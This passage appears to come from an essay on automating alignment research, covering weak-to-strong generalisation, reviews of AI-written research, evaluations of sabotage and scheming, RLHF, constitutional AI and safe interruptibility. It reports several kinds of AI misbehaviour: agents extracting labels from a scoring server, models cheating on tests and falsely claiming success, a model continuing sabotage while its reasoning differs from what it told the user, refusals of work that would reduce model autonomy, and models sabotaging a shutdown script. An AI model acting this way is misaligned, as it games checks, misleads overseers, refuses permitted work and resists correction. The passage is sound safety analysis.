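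They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with mistakes. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. In principle the large model could simply copy the mistakes. The hope was that it already understood the task from its earlier training, so that poor labels would be enough to show it what people wanted. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct labels too, which gave a ceiling. Their score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

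PGR = (score with weak labels − small model's score) / (ceiling − small model's score).

Suppose a small model is right 60% of the time about whether a café owner's budget contains an error, and a large model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time. If the large model reaches 81% when trained on the small model's labels instead, PGR is 21/30, or 0.7. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

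Large models trained by smaller ones nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. The results were measured by how much of the gap the student closed between its teacher's performance and what the student could achieve if trained on correct answers. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, ordinary training recovered a median of about 25% of this gap. Adding a term that rewarded the student for trusting its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's, raised the median to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, and training a chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next, helped. The chain made no difference on reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer), where ordinary training recovered only about 10%. None of the methods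 worked everywhere, and the team did not recommend any of them for real use.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict rewards so that people would not have to give every reward themselves. This method, reward modelling, later became a standard part of training chatbots. It is a clear exception to the pattern in which the problems outlast the first methods proposed for them.

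Burns and colleagues also drew on a theoretical problem called eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check. The theorists feared that a model trained on human judgements would learn to predict what a person would say, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues could measure something like this by counting how often the student repeated its teacher's errors. Students repeated some of the errors, but larger students did so less than smaller ones.

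The setup spread quickly among researchers outside OpenAI. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) analysed it mathematically, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved limits on how well the student can do. The second paper's results imply that the teacher must be reasonably good and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long. The last point fits what Burns and colleagues had seen on their reward-modelling task, where a student with a much weaker teacher often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's mistakes.

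### AI agents take up the 2023 score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used the 2023 definition of PGR, adapted the 2023 diagram, and started their graph of the agents' progress from the 2023 method. Two of the researchers, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had worked on the original study. The team changed one rule, allowing any method that got good performance out of the strong model, even if it did not depend on generalisation from weak labels.

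Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), sharing findings on a forum and code in a common store. Each could propose an idea, train models and send its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score. The supervisor was an open model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion, small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The agents worked on a dataset about which chat answers people prefer. The researchers held back two more datasets, on checking mathematics and checking code, to see whether the ideas would transfer.

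For the human baseline, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

The comparison is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let the agents practise on the final test.

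The transfer results are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it about doubled the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it gained half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well short of the best. They suspected they had not drawn a strong enough signal from the larger model. Still, this was the only attempt to use the work on a commercial model, and it gave no reason to adopt it.

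The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents even extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their answer to one example at a time and watching whether the PGR went up. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Amodei and colleagues described this kind of behaviour, called reward hacking, in 2016, which shows that a problem statement can describe the behaviour of systems nobody has built yet.

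The AI agents could take up weak-to-strong generalisation mainly because of features that Burns and colleagues had chosen to make the work convenient for human researchers. The setup worked with any pair of models and any task with correct answers, and it needed no human participants, so results came back quickly. An agent needs the same features to try hundreds of ideas unsupervised. The original sandwiching design would have been much harder to hand over to agents, because each attempt would have needed new work from both non-experts and experts.

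People still chose two models with a wide enough gap between them, built datasets that the models could not solve from memory, and removed patterns that gave the answers away. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing the measures used to score agents' work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Some others are also easy to score, and in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later set agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure.

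In a part of the experiment directly relevant to the 2025 post, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. They also ran nine agents with no starting points. Those agents soon converged on similar ideas and ended with a lower score, though still almost three times the human baseline.

A few words of human direction therefore helped, but seemingly by spreading the agents out. The result is little evidence that the directions contained much insight. In smaller trials, detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse than vague directions.

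### What a flawed framing could cost

One reader of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* objected that current work on agent foundations might point in the wrong direction, in which case handing it to AI researchers could entrench bad ideas. The reader thought it might be better to give AI systems less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods and checking.

Weak-to-strong generalisation shows how this could happen. Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might make the problem look too easy. A future model trained on enormous amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, while their large models had never trained to imitate small ones. A method could therefore score 0.97 with a small model as teacher and fail with a human teacher, whose errors the student could copy much more easily. The theorists who took up the framing had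 years in which someone could have noticed such a flaw. The agents covered most of the score's range in five days, and their job did not include looking for flaws in the score. A score of 0.97 also leaves little room to measure further progress on this test, whether or not the underlying problem is any nearer to a solution.

The alternative is to let AI researchers choose their own framing. Those with good judgement will probably notice what is wrong with a human framing, but they would also have done fairly well without it. Those with poor judgement will be helped a great deal by a good framing and misled by a bad one. The post's argument therefore matters most for AI systems that are much better at carrying out research than at choosing it. Africa described them in similar terms in March 2026. He thought an AI could suggest twenty ways of making a vague concern precise, but could not be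 trusted to pick the one that captured it. His team had not found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas, so people are not reliably good at this either.

A framing does less damage if its known defects are listed with it. Burns and colleagues listed the defects in theirs and asked later researchers to fix them. Besides the problem of easily copied errors, they worried that their models might have seen answers to the test tasks in training. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this second problem by choosing datasets that a model could not solve from memory. The first problem remains because the teacher Wen and colleagues used was still a small model.

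### Better uses of the time

The same reader guessed, without evidence, that short timelines cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. The reader argued that time spent on theory is time not spent on testing existing models, monitoring or policy. The guess is still useful to work with because some problems take far more effort to set out than others. Cotra's proposal was an essay, but turning a similar idea into a measurable problem took twelve people at OpenAI, with access to models that outsiders could not train.

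Suppose a theory would take people 20 researcher-years to complete, and short timelines cut its value to a tenth. Completing it by hand now looks like a poor use of time. But suppose someone could spend half a year writing up the central question, the failed attempts and a test for success. If this captures a quarter of the remaining value, it yields 2.5% of the theory's original value for 2.5% of the original work, which is the same return per hour that the whole theory offered when timelines were long. The write-up is worthwhile only if it captures a reasonable share of the value and the theory was worth developing to begin with. The calculation doesn't justify spending all of the next two years extending the theory.

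Work that needs calendar time also has to start now. One commenter gave the example of ageing research, which depends on following people for decades. The nearest equivalent in alignment might be a record of how successive models behaved on the same test, which would be hard to compile later because developers often withdraw old models.

### Convenient arguments

The reader's last objection was that researchers who have spent years on slow theory will want a reason to keep going. Another commenter more bluntly called the argument a way to make people feel better about what they already do. That commenter also thought AI researchers would not be trustworthy, which would be an objection to any plan for handing research to AI.

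Theorists do have a motive, and so does Anthropic, which sells the model that did so well on weak-to-strong supervision and benefits if people believe that AI can do alignment research. Motives are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. A theorist who accepts this argument and carries on exactly as before is probably using it as an excuse, because accepting it should change how she works. She should write for a reader who cannot ask her questions, record the dead ends and leave the laborious parts for later. Wen and colleagues point out that scientists usually publish only what worked, while their own agents logged every failure, and that later agents could learn from such a record.

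The three histories may also make the argument look better than it is, because all three framings succeeded. Researchers surely proposed others in the same years that nobody took up, and a fair estimate of a new framing's value would include those. The histories also don't test the post's own examples. AI agents took up weak-to-strong generalisation after people had defined a numerical score for it, and no comparable score seems to exist for agent foundations or decision theory. The closest case is eliciting latent knowledge, an unsolved theoretical problem that gave Burns and colleagues a specific failure to measure. Human researchers had to turn that theory into an experiment, and they did so more than two years before any agent worked on the result.

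## The case for building the ability to check AI-produced research

The agents that worked on weak-to-strong generalisation needed little supervision because a server scored everything they tried. Most alignment research has no such server, so someone has to read an agent's report and decide whether to believe it. Producing more reports does not help people who cannot tell the good ones from the bad. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people will often misjudge these reports without noticing, even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

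### How errors could go unnoticed

They consider a plan much like Leike's. People first confirm that the current AI agents are not *scheming*, which here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim. Those agents then help people check whether the next generation is scheming, and the process repeats with each new generation. Each round ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer puts the new agent to work. The worst outcome is a confident but wrong assessment.

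Any assessment has to rely on stand-ins such as honesty tests, and assessors may misjudge how much these reveal about the real agent. They can also make mistakes when combining the results. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all share one assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose assessors initially put the chance that the next agent is scheming at 20%. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each of which would have been half as likely if the agent were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results would have been reassuring whatever the agent was like. Under these assumptions, the chance of scheming is about 1 in 40, and a hundred more papers based on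 the same theory would barely change it. Treating the ten papers as independent would therefore understate the chance of scheming by a factor of 100, even if each paper were sound on its own terms.

People might not catch such mistakes, because human judgement on hard questions can be wrong in the same direction for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics can tolerate errors like this because later experiments expose them. But in alignment, people may discover that an assessment was overconfident only after they release a dangerous agent. Training agents on people's ratings of their research would not solve the problem, since the agents would learn to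 produce whatever convinces the raters.

All of this also applies to human research, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research should be harder to find. One is optimisation pressure. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly the ones judges miss. Something similar happens when an agent can revise and resubmit. If a reviewer catches a flawed report nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, the report has about a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts.

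Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent that writes a test for scheming might save it as scheming_test.py, and the model being tested could read the file name and behave well. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test might reveal its purpose in ways that no human reviewer would check.

Another reason is that agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same errors, so a second copy's agreement is only weak evidence that a result is correct. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the links between results become harder to trace. Finally, research on systems far more capable than people may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

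The support for these reasons is uneven. Models do produce work that only looks finished. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' system cards showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed them in 29% of samples. But people caught those cases, and the argument is about cases they would miss, which nobody can count directly. The concern that AI will produce arguments too hard to follow is a prediction about systems that do not exist yet. Human researchers also share blind spots, especially in a field as small as alignment.

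### Which research people can judge

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can judge much of the research that agents would do first. Of his three kinds of research, the easiest to judge is *number-go-up* research, which raises a single number. He thinks people have a good record of judging *normal science* because experiments keep correcting bad ideas and mathematics provides strict ways to check an argument. *Conceptual* research has neither experiments nor mathematics to check it when someone has to judge it, and people in fields like philosophy and futurism often go on disagreeing.

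The categories depend on how people can check the work. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Research can move between categories. Deceptive alignment was mostly a subject for theorists until models became capable enough for researchers to test some claims about it.

He hopes that automating normal science will help with the conceptual part. If agents could do experimental alignment research as well as the best people, developers could set huge numbers of them to work on methods of checking. For example, two AI systems could argue for a true and a false answer, to test whether a judge who doesn't know the answer at first ends up choosing the true one. Physicists who don't know string theory could use an AI to try to reproduce recent results in the field that weren't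 in its training data. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them.

Besides checking an agent's output, people could study how it behaves on problems they can check, and use that to decide how far to trust it on problems they can't. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because he doubts that the suspect could invent one. The method works only if the agent isn't deliberately distorting the evidence.

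Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it seems. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to fit together many kinds of evidence, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could assess a first alignment MVP without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think that even tasks that seem clear-cut contain judgement calls, and that these add up. Much depends on how many errors would show up in safe experiments on weaker models, where people can still correct them, and neither essay provides a way to estimate that.

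Carlsmith also worries about a more practical obstacle. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research to train an AI on and few experts to give it feedback. Those experts disagree about which existing work is good, so a developer that wants research at the level of a top expert has to decide whose judgment to use.

### How agents do on open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two research questions that had no score to improve. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables have changed in character.

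For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own AI use, rented chips for experiments and full internet access. The original authors had spent months on the same question, and the agent could not look up their answer. They then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both of their papers were still clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing useful and concluded that no such signal existed, which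 the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the experts later made. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. Part of the trouble was that the AI reviews listed fatal flaws among many minor ones. They usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise good work or would have rejected any paper.

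Experts easily spotted these errors, so the study doesn't show people missing mistakes. But the graders had already worked out their own answers, which nobody will have done for most questions people want AI to solve. Kirgis and colleagues also found some reassuring evidence on honesty, with no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make their papers more persuasive. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check them, caught every case.

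The study is small, with two trial runs, two main runs and a repeat of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models have appeared since.

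Before seeing the results, twelve collaborators predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected errors that the agents could not resolve. This is a reason to be cautious about anyone's forecast of which research tasks AI will find hard.

Agents do much better when a benchmark measures their success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, also running Opus 4.8, that train models to be less deceptive or less prone to flattery, and notes that benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. Giving the agents human-written ideas to start from did not improve their results. Using benchmarks avoids the problem of flawed human judgement only if people chose the benchmarks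 well.

### Whether agents sabotage safety research

The argument about undetected errors assumes that the agents are not sabotaging the work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested that assumption in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. Another AI played the user and supplied the computer's responses. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would change the model itself or a different one, and whether a person was involved. For example, a model might have to write training data that would make its successor less concerned with preserving itself, and it could do the job badly on purpose.

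An AI grader flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage. The researchers read some of these and judged each one a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work openly, for example because they objected to research that would make models less autonomous.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger round of tests, with 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. Again, none of them sabotaged the research unprompted, and the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. The institute added a harder test, in which the model takes over a task that an earlier assistant has already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that the earlier assistant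 had reasoned about, its private reasoning didn't match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and UK AISI doesn't know why.

These results are weak evidence that models will behave well in real research. If each scenario were an independent sample of real work, finding no sabotage in 297 would put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. An agent that did thousands of tasks a week could stay under that rate and still sabotage dozens. Models can also tell the scenarios from real work, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. In the first round, the models could barely tell simulations of ordinary coding jobs from real ones, but they could tell the sabotage scenarios apart, often because the situations were so sensitive. In the second round, all four models reliably recognised the tests when the evaluators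 asked.

The two rounds also share much of their method, so the second adds less evidence than its size suggests. The first round had another problem that matters for research into checking. Souly and colleagues had no confirmed cases of sabotage, so they found it hard to tune their AI grader and had to rely on people reading transcripts.

### What to fund now

Someone persuaded by the case for checking would first fund examples with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, as in sandwiching, and research finished after an AI's training data ended, so that the AI has to work out results that people already know. Experts could add reports with planted errors and explain each error.

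The collection needs both sound and flawed research, because a reviewer that rejects everything would get a perfect score on flawed research alone. Suppose agents write 100 reports, of which 80 contain a serious flaw. A reviewer that catches 90% of the flawed reports and accepts 70% of the sound ones will accept 8 flawed reports and 14 sound ones, so more than a third of the accepted reports are flawed. Without sound examples, nobody could measure the 70% acceptance rate needed to calculate that share.

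Researchers could then use the collection to compare methods of scalable oversight. Most of these methods break a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the current versions would work for safety assessments. Experts would still disagree on some of the smaller judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine smaller judgements that depend on one another, as in the example of ten papers that share a theory. The institute's researchers therefore propose testing whether agents can predict sets of related events, which would show whether they can combine such evidence correctly.

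They also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a large body of research and another team looks for them with AI help. The contest would produce a record of the kinds of error that each form of review misses, which is about as close as anyone can get to counting undetected errors. Another proposal would leave people with much less to check. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and researchers would score the agent on how well a different agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone.

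The other large item is testing how training generalises. Developers might train an agent on a task people can score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope it gets better at a task they can't score, such as designing a new honesty test. But the agent could instead learn the flaws of the existing tests. To find out how often that happens, researchers need tasks where they also know the answer to the harder question.

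### Whether AI will soon do the checking

AI may soon become good at checking research, and people could then leave much of this work until later. Carlsmith notes that nearly every industry that wants to automate difficult work needs reliable ways to judge it, so developers have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research quality could drive rapid progress, because developers could train agents against it. Their AI reviewers already identified many of the right objections.

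Carlsmith acknowledges that the commercial incentive has limits. When a bad check ruins a training run, the developer tries again, so companies can tolerate checks that would be too weak for a safety assessment. Developers may also automate AI research long before they solve the problem in other sciences, which would leave little time to use the solution. An AI judge could have the same blind spots as the agents it checks. If developers train agents against it, the agents will learn its weaknesses, as they would a human reviewer's.

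Some of this work can wait for AI agents. Once researchers have a fixed set of examples with known answers, agents could probably take only days to do much of the tuning that makes a debate method score well on them, so people would do better to leave most of it to them. The agents can't supply the known answers, because people would have no independent way to check them. Finished research is also a good test only until a new model trains on it. A laboratory that sets aside some unpublished results this year will have test material that nobody can recreate in 2028, except by using older and weaker models.

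Labelling these examples will be slow. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of work from specialists, who are scarce, to grade only two papers. The labels would also reflect the experts' disagreements about what good alignment research is. Experts should disagree less about narrow questions, such as whether a particular conclusion follows from a particular experiment. Carlsmith makes a similar point about philosophy, where people rarely settle the big questions but often agree on whether an objection is strong.

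## Narrow technical results and which of them were adopted

The arguments for postponing research, setting out problems and building better checks all depend on guesses about which work will keep its value. Safety researchers have been inventing methods for about a decade, and what happened to those methods is some evidence. Narrow technical results are a sensible place to start because AI agents will probably reproduce them most easily. Two of these results now shape how developers train chatbots. Several others interested researchers a great deal, but there is no documented case of a developer using them.

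### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most people can say which of two pieces of business advice they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for good advice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those preferences into a score for training a model. The café owner's assistant learned to flatter through this kind of training. The version OpenAI used for its chatbots has three steps.

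1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many requests, and people rank them. A second model, the *reward model*, trains to predict the rankings.
3. The first model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to raise its scores.

The last two steps come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). If the reward model gives two answers scores of a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a three-point lead means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The formula dates from 1952 and works much like chess ratings.

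In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without letting them see the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds, so the 700 choices used for each robot task took less than an hour. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to reward with a formula. Other researchers had already trained agents on human ratings, but on much simpler tasks. The scale was new, since people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

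Getting from the backflip to a product took five years. Christiano tried the method on a language model in 2017, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. An OpenAI team finished a first language project in 2019 and then trained models to summarise text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied all three steps to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third.

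The contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 and usually followed harmful instructions. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model was trained on judgments that often conflicted.

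The two training stages for the full-size model used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues worried that developers might not adopt a technique with a high *alignment tax*, the extra resources or lost performance that come with making a model behave as intended. Their first attempt made the model worse at some standard language tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the third step.

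OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. It acknowledged that ChatGPT was often long-winded, partly because the people who ranked its answers preferred longer ones that looked more thorough. *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) reports that, by some estimates, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch.

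Other developers also adopted RLHF. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of public documents for six families of models from five companies, describes RLHF or something similar as the standard way to align a language model. The method's parts have changed a good deal, though. The 2017 experiments and InstructGPT used different learning algorithms. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this variant simpler and often strong, though a carefully tuned version of the older method can beat it on harder problems. Most versions still use comparisons between two answers.

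### Whether someone else would have built it

Christiano later explained why he had worked on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI would have people judge a model's actions and then train the model on those judgements. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until nobody could stop it. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in these deeper problems. He wanted to remove that objection first. A working method would also let researchers test predictions about how it would fail, and provide parts for more ambitious methods such as debate between AI systems.

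Critics within the safety community argued that RLHF trains away the visible symptoms of misalignment and so gives people a false sense of security. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that developers would otherwise have used cruder fixes. The critics' other main complaint was that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, which brought dangerous systems closer.

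The second complaint depends on what would have happened without the safety researchers. One critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the only other developer to have built its own version was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free chat program that anyone could use, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on well-written example conversations, without any rankings, would have had a very similar effect. He also believed that an OpenAI researcher whose team had built ChatGPT would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good on his own.

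The two sides cited several comparisons, none of which cleanly isolated the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and which an outsider guessed had not been trained with RLHF. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since even older models without RLHF repeated themselves less. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* makes a third comparison. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a chatbot called Galactica, built on the same basic technology but without OpenAI's training on human feedback, and withdrew it after complaints that it invented facts. But Meta had built Galactica mainly for scientific text, so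 human feedback was not the only difference.

Christiano's and his critic's estimates of the harm were closer than their argument suggests. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion and credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of it, or 2–5%. Christiano found that share plausible and thought an increase of that size would bring very advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks because he expected more of the extra money to go directly into building such systems. Christiano's wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought very advanced AI forward by a few days. All of these numbers are guesses. Nearly all developers now use RLHF, but that does not settle the dispute, since they might have copied OpenAI or needed the method anyway.

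If Christiano is right that others would have built RLHF, his work made it arrive sooner. He considers that worthwhile, since most research speeds things up in this way. The argument against his work that he found most convincing is that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on ideas they could test on small models. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF, such as debate, did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than those it turned out to need. This is an example of what Ord called nearsightedness, even though RLHF itself succeeded.

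RLHF was not a complete solution, even though it was commercially successful. Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2023 that his team did not think RLHF would scale.

### Constitutional AI

The second adopted method reduces the need for human judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They gave the model a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

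In the first stage, the researchers send the model a harmful request, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model gives a bad answer, and the researchers tell it to say what is harmful about that answer and then rewrite it. After several rounds, each using a principle drawn at random, the researchers train the model on its final answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each harmful request and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace the human rankings in the second step of RLHF, except for the helpfulness rankings, which people still provide. The rest of the process is the same.

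The researchers used around ten principles in place of tens of thousands of human labels. In tests with paid raters, the resulting models were less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. The raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which suited a method designed to avoid evasive answers. The method also needed a model that RLHF had already made helpful, so it extended RLHF and could hardly have come before it.

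Anthropic has trained its Claude models with constitutional methods since 2023. It published a new constitution in January 2026 and wrote that the document played an even more central role in training than before. Claude now uses it to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. The original principles have since been replaced. Bai and colleagues had chosen them in what they called a fairly ad hoc way and wanted a wider group of people to rework them. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the 2026 version relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, though it keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

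The method has also spread beyond the company that invented it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it used the constitutional approach, with its model's own votes as feedback, where no program could check an answer automatically. It reports better results in subjective evaluations of quality. DeepSeek therefore adopted an idea from harmlessness research largely because it was a cheap way to improve a model in general. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls training on AI feedback a major new trend and notes that it costs much less than human feedback, while early studies found it about as good or better on benchmarks.

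### Four methods with no documented use

No developer publishes a list of methods it has rejected, so any evidence that nobody uses a method is indirect. According to Chalkidis, developers align language models by first teaching them to follow instructions, then using RLHF or similar methods, increasingly with feedback written by AI, and a newer technique that trains models to reason in line with stated objectives. This outline includes none of the four methods below, but a developer could still use one of them privately or outside the main training process.

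The first is *safe interruptibility*, which Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2016 for agents that learn by trial and error while people occasionally stop them. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching boxes from the yard and 7 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and then someone switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Fetching boxes therefore earns 5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The interruptions have unintentionally changed what it learns to do.

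A safely interruptible agent learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, already has this property. It rates an action by the best thing the agent could do next, even if someone forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa, another common algorithm, rates an action by what the agent actually does next, so interruptions affect its ratings, though a small change to the algorithm fixes this.

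Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the danger would come from an agent that keeps learning from reward while people use it. Today's chatbots mostly learn during training, so pressing "stop" mid-answer teaches them nothing. The worry now is that a model will read that someone is about to shut it down and act to prevent it, and a different learning algorithm wouldn't help with that. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script that was meant to shut them down before they finished a set of problems.

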